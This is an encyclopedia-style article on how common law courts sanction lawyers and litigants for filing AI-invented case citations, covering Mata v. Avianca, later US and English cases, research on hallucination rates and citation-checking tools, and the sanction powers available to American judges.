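# Court penalties for AI-invented legal citations in common law countries

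## What an invented authority is and which duties it breaches

Since 2023, courts in many common law countries have penalised lawyers and people representing themselves for filing documents that cite cases an artificial intelligence tool made up. The tools are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words. The penalties range from a public rebuke, through fines and costs orders, to contempt proceedings and the loss of the case. According to the paper *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker lists 2,203 such court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

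### Why courts depend on citations

In a common law system, past judgments are a source of law. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it on the same point, while a decision from another region or country may persuade a judge but is not binding. A lawyer who argues that a claim was filed in time therefore has to show the judge earlier cases that support the argument. An authority is a judgment, statute or other legal source that a lawyer cites to support an argument. Judges do not have time to research every point themselves, so they largely trust lawyers to cite honestly.

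Each authority has a reference that readers can use to find it. A reader who looks up "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" should find a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The English reference "[2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin)" refers to judgment number 2435 of the High Court in 2020, from its Administrative Court. Anyone can search for these references in a free database, such as the one the National Archives keeps for England, or in a commercial one such as Westlaw. Confirming that a case exists is quick, but establishing that it doesn't takes longer because the searcher has to rule out a typing error or an unpublished decision.

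Both references come from real court papers, but neither leads to the case named beside it. The English one was given for *El Gendi*, a supposed ruling on housing for homeless people, which Dame Victoria Sharp examined in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). That reference belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The American one was given for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the best known of the invented authorities in *Mata v. Avianca*.

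### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

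Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how the filing was prepared. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He prompted it to argue the point, then provide case law, then show him more cases. Schwartz had no right to appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the authorities.

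Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away.

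The copies that LoDuca filed on 25 April were excerpts, and ChatGPT had also generated the invented ones. *Varghese* had a docket number and named three real federal judges as its panel, though one of them sat on a different appeals court. It began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but became a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board. Another opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. In May Castel issued a show-cause order, which requires a lawyer or party to explain why the court should not penalise them. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May, after that order.

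Castel acted chiefly under Rule 11, the federal rule under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. If the opponent raises a breach, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and objectively unreasonable conduct is enough for a penalty. If the judge raises it unprompted, as here, the appeals court that covers New York requires subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer knew or deliberately avoided knowing. Castel accepted that poor and sloppy research would not meet that test. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz did so by keeping quiet after he looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, and by telling the court that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.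 Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April.

Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. (Sharp's judgment two years later misreports it as $5,000 each.) The lawyers also had to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of one of the six invented opinions, enclosing the ruling. Castel did not order an apology, reasoning that a compelled apology is not sincere. He also did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline, according to *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap on the Wrist From Court* (2023), on the legal news site Above the Law. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it was out of time.

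### How a model comes to invent a case

Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that the website could make up a case. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the patterns that recur there. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that recurring patterns such as grammar come out nearly right, while isolated facts produce errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The format of a legal citation, with two surnames, a volume number, "F.3d", a page and a year, recurs throughout the training text, but the fact that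 a particular case is on a particular page may appear there once or never. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation whose details are a guess.

Later training could teach a model to decline instead. But developers mostly judge models by the share of questions answered correctly, and on that measure "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them correct. Schwartz got a very similar result. Models now vary a great deal in how often they invent citations. When *NitiBench+* (2026) tested citations of Thai statutes from memory, 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while some small models invented about a fifth.

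### The kinds of false citation

An invented authority is a cited case or other source that does not exist. False citations also include citations of real cases that get the reference, quotation or description wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in American court filings into five kinds.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | No such case exists | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented plaintiff cited in a Nevada federal court |
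| Name and reference do not match | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in *Mata*: the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, but the reference leads to *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the passage | A citation to page 511 for a passage on page 514 |
| Invented quotation | The quoted words appear nowhere in the case | A sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", which a plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
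| Real case misdescribed | The case does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, which a Pennsylvania lawyer cited for a rule about defamation claims that the decision does not contain |

One citation can have several of these faults, and one filing usually does. Besides invented cases, the *Mata* filing cited some real ones, and Castel found that only one of those fully supported the point made. A wrong page number may be an ordinary slip of the kind lawyers have always made. Misdescription is the hardest fault to catch, because the case exists and often concerns the right subject. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against a government department and asks how long there is to appeal. An answer of 30 days can cite a genuine rule on appeal deadlines and so pass a check that the source exists, but the next rule gives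 60 days whenever a federal agency is a party.

### The duties, and their age

Three professional duties bear on these errors, all of which predate generative AI. The duty of candour requires lawyers not to mislead the court and to correct errors promptly. Rule 3.3 of New York's professional conduct rules forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. English barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and English solicitors must not mislead one even by omission. The American Bar Association's 1908 canons of ethics were the first of three sets of national model standards that Andrews traces in *Ethical limits on civil litigation advocacy*. The canon on candour, reprinted in Putney's *Section 22 Candor And Fairness*, condemned lawyers who knowingly misquoted a decision or cited one they knew to be overruled.

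People faked authorities before they had chatbots. Sharp recalled a barrister who served a 12-month prison sentence for deliberately causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court, and who was disbarred in 2008. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico.

A lawyer who sincerely believes that a chatbot's invented case exists does not knowingly mislead the court by citing it. The duty of competence still covers much of this conduct, since it depends on whether the lawyer did the work properly, whatever the lawyer believed. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warned its members that misleading a court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent. Sharp held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before relying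 on them. She gave little weight to a barrister's excuse that she lacked paid databases, because the barrister could have used the free National Archives site or the library of her Inn of Court, the professional society to which she belonged.

The duty of candour applies again once somebody questions the citation, because the lawyer then has reason to doubt it, and staying silent becomes a separate breach. Rule 11 works similarly. Its certification covers "later advocating" a paper as well as filing it, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it cannot be found violates the rule again. Most of the conduct Castel held against Schwartz took place after 15 March.

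The remaining duty is to take responsibility for other people's work. LoDuca relied on a colleague of more than 25 years and asked him nothing. Under the English solicitors' code, solicitors stay accountable for work that others do on their behalf, and Sharp treated AI output the same way as a trainee's research. In a case she decided together with *Ayinde*, the solicitor Abid Hussain had taken his legal research from his client, Hamad Al-Haroun, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Sharp accepted that Hussain had not realised this but still held him responsible. In the United States, Rule 11 also makes the law firm responsible, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

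### Who pays, and who disciplines

The same breach has different consequences for a lawyer in different countries, partly because of who normally pays for a lawsuit. In England, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, the loser usually pays a good part of the winner's legal costs. Judges there routinely decide who bears which costs, and a personal costs order, which makes the lawyer pay instead of the client, extends that practice. English courts can make their version, the wasted costs order, when a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused a party needless expense, even if the lawyer did not act in bad faith.

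In American courts, by contrast, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose, under what is called the American rule. An opponent who has spent a day searching for invented cases recovers nothing unless the judge has a specific power to award fees. That power can come from Rule 11, from a federal statute on lawyers who multiply proceedings unreasonably, or from the court's inherent power, which is its non-statutory authority over its proceedings and the people who appear before it. Under Rule 11, the judge can award fees only if the opponent has asked for sanctions by motion. A judge who acts under the rule without a motion can order a payment into court, as Castel did, but not a payment to the other side.

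Professional discipline is a separate process, run by different bodies in each country. In England the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers and the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors. In Canada each province or territory has a law society that handles discipline, and in Australia state and territory bodies do so. South Africa has a national Legal Practice Council. In Singapore complaints start with the Law Society, and the most serious go to a court of three judges.

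In the United States, lawyer discipline is mainly handled by the states, under the authority of their courts. For example, the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In Re Canons of Professional Ethics* (1936), gave the bar association's canons official standing as a guide in conduct cases. In New York, a grievance committee brings the charges and an appeals court decides them, as in the Appellate Division, First Department's *Matter of Zareh* (2026). A lawyer can also face discipline from more than one body for the same conduct. In *Matter of Matos*, the federal patent and trademark office had already reprimanded a lawyer and required him to take a two-hour course on generative AI when the New York committee asked the court to censure him publicly.

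## How false citations are checked, found and investigated

A full check of one citation has six steps, and a false citation can pass the early ones.

### The six steps

The first step is to search a database for the citation to see whether the case exists. If nothing comes up, the case may still be real, because the free American databases have gaps. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, had no record of 2,854 of them, or about one in ten. Most of the missing ones used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. To check a case that is missing from the free databases, a lawyer needs a commercial service, which can bill up to $100 for a query, or the federal courts' own records system, which charges by the page. Canada's CanLII is free and generally complete for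 judgments since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could call the same check "a simple search on CanLII".

A search hit does not prove that a case exists either, because the name may appear in a ruling that punished someone for citing it. After Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text and turned its citations into links, which led to other invented cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The publishers removed the text within days. They now put a warning at the top of any judgment that discusses invented citations and disable the links, although they have occasionally linked an invented case to a real case with the same citation.

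The second step is to open the judgment at that reference and compare the names. The third is to search the judgment for any quoted words. Both are quick once the lawyer has the text.

The fourth step, checking the page, is harder to do for free because the official page numbers come from commercial publishers. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' checking software retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

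The fifth step, which usually takes the longest, is to read the case and decide whether it supports the point. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum appeal in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a brief cited *Singh v. Gonzales* as a ruling that minor translation errors do not make an applicant unbelievable. *Singh* is a real immigration case, but it is about a motion to reopen that was filed too late.

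The sixth step is to check whether the case is still good law, since a later court may have overruled it. Lawyers use a citator, an index of how later judgments have treated each case. American lawyers call this Shepardizing, after a man in Illinois who started such a service in 1873, according to *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (2025), a decision of Minnesota's Hennepin County District Court. CourtListener has no equivalent. Westlaw also sells a tool called Quick Check, which lists the authorities in any brief a lawyer uploads, including an opponent's. In *Nuvola*, Judge Laurie Miller did not accept Quick Check as a substitute for a traditional check, but she took its existence as proof that lawyers can check citations efficiently.

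The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer who confirms that the cases are real and roughly on the subject has met only the bare minimum, and that a competent one "must also read and reason". The judges based this duty on the court's rules, under which whoever signs a brief attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy, whether the draft came from a colleague, a junior or a chatbot. Using AI for the research is not in itself a breach, but signing and filing a brief that fails this standard is.

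### How often chatbots get citations wrong

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT produces false case citations. They gave 92 prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default for free users. The prompts asked for legal documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

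About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. That rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations would have about a 17% chance of at least one bad citation at the lower rate and about a 64% chance at the higher one. These rates are a minimum because they exclude invented quotations and misdescribed cases.

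Citations from newer models also became harder to check. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 later citations. For one GPT-4o model, the median was 105. Obscure cases may suit an argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise them and a free database is less likely to have them. The newer models also put more citations in each document.

The last model tested in that experiment was from late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* tested models available in October 2026 on the narrower question of whether a model will answer that none of the authorities it is given fits. Each of the 5,314 items was a passage from an American judgment that cited a case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from a list or answer that none of them applied. In 1,670 items, the researcher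 had replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case.

The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the older GPT-4o-mini did worst, but Anthropic's recent Claude Haiku 5.5 also picked a wrong holding 81% of the time. All six cost less than a dollar per thousand questions, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none. The results therefore apply to a lawyer who pastes some cases into a cheap chatbot and asks which one helps, but they provide little evidence of how the strongest models would perform at full effort with a search tool.

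### Software that checks citations

Language models can also check citations. Liu and colleagues tested several models on 1,300 excerpts with known errors. They took 1,000 from real federal appeal briefs written before chatbots were in use, and planted errors of all five kinds in half of them. The researchers checked the other 300 by hand; these were case descriptions that language models had written for an earlier study. They gave the models tools to search case law and the web, with up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

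GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors in the portion reserved for testing (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that point to a real error), was 55.0%. Since F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, its precision was about 41%.

For every 100 warnings, the user would find 41 errors and 59 false alarms, and roughly one error in six would get no warning. The warnings would be less reliable in an ordinary brief, which would have a smaller share of false citations than the test set, where about a quarter were false. If errors were ten times rarer and false alarms just as common, only about one warning in fifteen would be right. Someone would have to look up every flagged citation by hand and could not assume that the rest were sound.

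GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, which it often could not check. Missing records also caused false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test portion that CourtListener could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false, whereas GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25.0%. GPT-5's more thorough checking took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

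A newer system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the model Opus 4.8, had a different balance of errors. About three-quarters of its warnings were right (76.1% precision), but it missed more than a third of the errors (62.8% recall), for an F1 of 68.8%. *Commit or Abstain?* found a similar trade-off when it accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but the system sent more items for human review even though the right holding was available, up from 3.0% to 12.7%.

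Such tools are useful before filing, when a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and catching a real error may save a lawyer's career. They also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. None of them is accurate enough to replace the fifth step, reading the case.

### Why a paid research tool does not remove the duty

AI tools from established legal publishers still hallucinate, though many lawyers assume they are safe. These tools search a database of real cases and write an answer from what they find, so they should invent fewer cases than a chatbot that answers without searching. Magesh and colleagues tested several of them in 2024, including some that the sellers advertised as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier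 study.

Those figures depend on a broad definition of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted answers that misstated the law or cited a real case that did not support them, while some sellers counted only invented cases. The Ninth Circuit preferred the broad definition and repeated the researchers' argument that, under the narrow one, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. Typical mistakes included presenting the losing side's argument as the court's decision and ignoring which courts must follow which others. The queries were run more than two years ago, and the tools may well have improved since, but in June 2026 the judges knew of no newer independent data.

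*United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in a criminal appeal from Kentucky, describes how such an error reached the court. Steven Howe, whom the court had appointed at public expense to argue that John Farris's sentence was too long, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. He worked on the resulting draft for six hours, then filed it. The judges became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

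The authorities in question were all real, but three quotations were false. The brief also claimed the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence. Checking only the case names and references would have missed these errors. Howe admitted he had not properly verified the draft, and said he was unfamiliar with the program and had a clean 40-year record. The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse him, and that lawyers should learn how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even when it comes from a trusted supplier. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent the opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

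*Commit or Abstain?* describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on 2 October 2026, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Who finds the errors

Opposing lawyers often find false citations first, and sometimes judges do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). An opponent has a motive to look and usually has to read the brief to answer it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff, challenging a change to military health coverage, pointed out in his reply that a government lawyer's brief contained invented quotations and misrepresented cases, and the court checked and agreed.

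If the opponent misses the errors, it is up to the judge and the law clerks to catch them as they review filings and research the arguments. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, dealt with a brief in which the only real case was one the other side had supplied. She complained that her court, among the busiest in the country, had "scant resources" for finding false citations.

Miller found the invented cases in *Nuvola*, a landlord and tenant dispute, by looking up the main authorities on both sides. The tenant's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, had given an AI program cases he had researched himself, expecting it to cite them, and did not check the result. The landlord's lawyer, John Braun, had not looked up the cases either, and explained that he had thought his own argument would win. The Hennepin County District Court fined Knaak $1,000, ordered him to give five talks on the dangers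 of AI, and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It did not penalise Braun, because he had cited nothing false, but Miller called his failure to check the cases troubling and wrote that lawyers on both sides must do "a basic cite-check" of each other's cases.

Legal experts disagree about whether that is a duty. Rule 11 covers what a lawyer presents to the court, and Braun had not presented Knaak's brief. In the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own papers are accurate. April Dawson, a law professor, argues in the same article that representing a client zealously includes reading the cases the other side relies on. Dawson's view makes sense because a lawyer who hasn't read the opponent's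 cases cannot answer them properly, but it supports a duty to the client more clearly than it supports fining the lawyer.

So far, missing an opponent's false citations has mostly hurt lawyers and their clients in other ways. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for citing invented cases. The appeal was frivolous, but the court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported the false citations. Another California appeals panel heard a dispute between former partners over a dog. One partner's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer did not notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. Her client appealed because the order relied on invented law. The panel agreed that it did but held that he had lost the right to complain. Unlike Braun, his lawyer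 had put the invented cases before the court herself.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found six cases that did not exist while reviewing the parties' briefs. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had brought a claim against the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. Two briefs for the city cited four of the false cases, and a brief for Withers cited the other two. Neither side had caught the other's false citations. Judge Aycock could not use these briefs to decide the city's request for judgment without a trial, and she cancelled the trial set for March 2026.

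### The order to explain, and the hearing

A court has to give lawyers notice and a fair chance to respond before it penalises them. In the United States it usually does so with a show-cause order. A typical example is the two-page order Aycock issued in December 2025 in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. It listed the six cases and the powers under which the judge might act: Rule 11, the court's local rules and its inherent power. It ordered all four lawyers to appear on a set date with two copies of each case cited in their own briefs, and to be ready to discuss any other authority they had cited.

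Demanding a copy of each cited opinion is a simple test, but *Mata* showed that a chatbot can write the missing opinion too. The Sixth Circuit avoided this problem in *Farris* by requiring copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis. It also asked Howe who wrote the briefs, whether that person used generative AI, how anyone checked the citations, and whether he had also used AI in the lower court. The answers let a court distinguish a careless lawyer from a dishonest one and decide who else was at fault.

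The order of events varies. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, the judge asked about invented quotations at a hearing, the lawyer admitted using AI, and only then did the judge issue a show-cause order. The lawyer replied in writing that he had used Claude Sonnet 4 for research and drafting. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), a New York state case about a collapsed house, the order came first, the hearing followed 13 days later, and the decision came in January 2026. English judges use a similar process, the Hamid procedure, to call lawyers to account.

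Some lawyers contest the inquiry itself. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) lists the objections in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case, including claims that the order intruded on confidential dealings with the client and came from improper private communications. The court still sanctioned the lawyers.

An inquiry into a few citations often uncovers more errors. After Aycock's order, one of Withers's lawyers prepared a chart of every citation in her side's filings and found more misstatements of law and an invented quotation. In a separate inquiry, Ninth Circuit judges checked other briefs that the lawyer under scrutiny had filed with them and found five more citations to nonexistent cases. One of those cases, "Eduardo v. Garland", was also cited in the brief that had started the inquiry.

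### Which lawyer answers

A brief often passes through a drafter, a supervisor and a local lawyer licensed to practise in that court. In *Withers*, each side had an out-of-state lawyer who had written the briefs with AI and a local lawyer whose signature was on them. The local lawyers had not read the citations and did not know that their colleagues used AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi assessed the four lawyers separately.

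| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Finding | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson, for Withers | Drafted with an AI program called First Drafts | Bad faith | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the court, course on AI |
| Kathryn Williams, for the city | Used AI research software | Bad faith | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
| Shauncey Ridgeway, for Withers | Local counsel; did not check the citations | Negligent | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
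| Mark McClinton, for the city | Local counsel; let Williams sign for him | Negligent | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

All four broke Rule 11. Unlike Castel in New York, Aycock did not have to find bad faith, because the Fifth Circuit's test is whether a lawyer acted reasonably at the time of signing. Negligence was enough to penalise the local lawyers under the rule. She had to find bad faith only to use her inherent power against the drafters.

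Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Aycock did not believe her and cited *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) had held in February that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. In March, two months after apologising to Aycock, Wilson filed two more papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock did not increase the penalty because of those filings, but concluded that the apology had been insincere.

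Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify AI output, and she knew that her software was not designed to cover Mississippi. Both facts counted against her. She argued that her statements of law were correct even if the cases were not. Aycock gave her no credit for what another judge had called "a stroke of pure luck". A lighter penalty for being right about the law would encourage lawyers who feel sure of it to skip checking their citations.

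Courts do not always sanction local lawyers for false citations. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities but sanctioned only two, at $3,000. The local lawyer had said that he received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Ridgeway and McClinton were both fined, although they had also accepted responsibility and had reported themselves to the Mississippi Bar. Mississippi's federal courts have a local rule that makes the resident lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case, and Aycock wanted to discourage local counsel from approving filings without checking them. Judges have wide discretion over sanctions, so a lawyer who signs unread work cannot count on being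 spared as the Delaware lawyer was.

Courts also do not excuse supervisors who blame their staff. The judges in *Farris* held that Howe could not delegate oversight of AI output to a non-lawyer. In the house-collapse case, the junior lawyer apparently used AI and then falsely denied it, while her supervisor believed that the firm had recently bought an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The firm may also have to pay. In June 2026, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over one brief, as reported in Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

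### Why denial makes matters worse

In *LNU v. Blanche*, Mike Sethi signed an asylum brief that cited two invented cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". His colleague William Rounds found them while preparing for the hearing; the government's lawyers had not reported them. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors by replacing the two cases with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had different names and references, one was from a different year, and neither supported the argument. The Ninth Circuit judges concluded that the two lawyers had tried to hide where the invented cases came from by picking the closest real ones they could find.

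At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, but minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that it was possible. He then revealed that the writer was not yet licensed to practise and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases. In their written response the two men said that their firm banned AI and that they had honestly suspected typing errors. The judges found this irrelevant because no typing error could have produced those citations. Even if Rounds did not know that the writer had used AI, he could not rule it out, and the judges wrote that candour includes admitting uncertainty.

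The judges also said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and the opponent, describe the kind of error, and explain how it happened. Replacing the invented case with a real one is not enough. Sethi had done that in another appeal, even after the show-cause order, and had listed two invented cases simply as "errors". The original brief had presented those cases as real, and he did not correct that falsehood in his notice.

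Sethi and Rounds's clients won the appeal, but the court fined the two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer in the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used to help write each filing. The judges said they imposed severe penalties because of the repeated lack of candour, and that an honest explanation in the first correction might have led to lighter ones.

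Other judges treat candour similarly. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had not been forthcoming about her use of AI, and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Knaak, whose remorse Miller thought genuine, paid $1,000. Howe admitted everything in his first reply and paid no fine, but he still lost the case, his fee for the appeal and the protection from scrutiny that comes with a clean disciplinary record.

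## Fines and fee awards in United States courts

The powers American judges use to penalise invented citations differ in how much fault the judge must find, what the judge can order and who gets the money.

### The available powers

| Power | Fault the court must find | Money the court can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | An unreasonable inquiry, judged objectively | A penalty, the opponent's fees, or both | The lawyer can withdraw the paper within 21 days |
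| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Negligence in some circuits, bad faith in the Second | A penalty | No fees for the opponent |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct | The extra costs and fees that the conduct caused | The lawyer must have multiplied the proceedings |
| Inherent power | Bad faith or its equivalent | A fine, fees, or both | Bad faith is hard to establish |
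| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal, even an inadvertent one | The opponent's fees and up to double its costs | No fines |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | A fine | Notice and a chance to respond |

Bush (2026) observed in *Whiting v. City of Athens* that federal trial judges have mostly used Rule 11 against false citations. A judge who acts without a motion must issue a show-cause order before imposing a money penalty, but the lawyer does not get the 21 days to withdraw the filing that they would get if an opponent had made the motion.

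Because that protection is missing, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith, as in *Mata*. The Ninth Circuit ordinarily reserves these penalties for conduct akin to contempt of court. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, requires only negligence, as Kearney (2026) explained in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*. Under that standard, Peter LoDuca's failure to look up any of the cases in *Mata* would have been enough for a penalty, even if he had not lied about a vacation. In every circuit, a Rule 11 penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in the same position from repeating the conduct.

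The federal statute 28 U.S.C. § 1927 makes lawyers personally liable for the extra costs and fees they cause when they multiply proceedings unreasonably and vexatiously. Appeals courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough or bad faith is required. Showing that the lawyer multiplied the proceedings at all can be harder. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes how a Texas trial judge ordered Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay one opponent about $13,000 under the statute because Jaffer had brought an identity theft claim without investigating it. The Fifth Circuit set that award aside in January 2026 because the false allegations had come to light so early that Jaffer had not multiplied the proceedings. By the same reasoning, the statute would fit a lawyer who defends an invented case through several more filings much better than one who withdraws it at once.

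A court's inherent power allows the widest range of orders, including fines, fee awards and removal from the case, but using it requires bad faith or something equivalent. To award fees under this power, a judge in the Sixth Circuit must find that the case was at least partly meritless, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper motive.

Rule 11 governs trial courts, so federal appeals courts need other powers to penalise lawyers. Rule 38 of the appellate rules lets them order compensation for the other side when an appeal is frivolous. Bush distinguished appeals that are frivolous as filed, because no argument could have won, from those that are frivolous as argued, because the lawyer's arguments were baseless. He held that invented cases make an appeal frivolous as argued, even if the lawyer could have made a respectable argument instead. Otherwise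 judges would have to work out the offending side's best case before they could sanction its lawyer. Rule 46(c) lets an appeals court discipline lawyers who practise before it, and the Fifth Circuit reads "discipline" to include fines.

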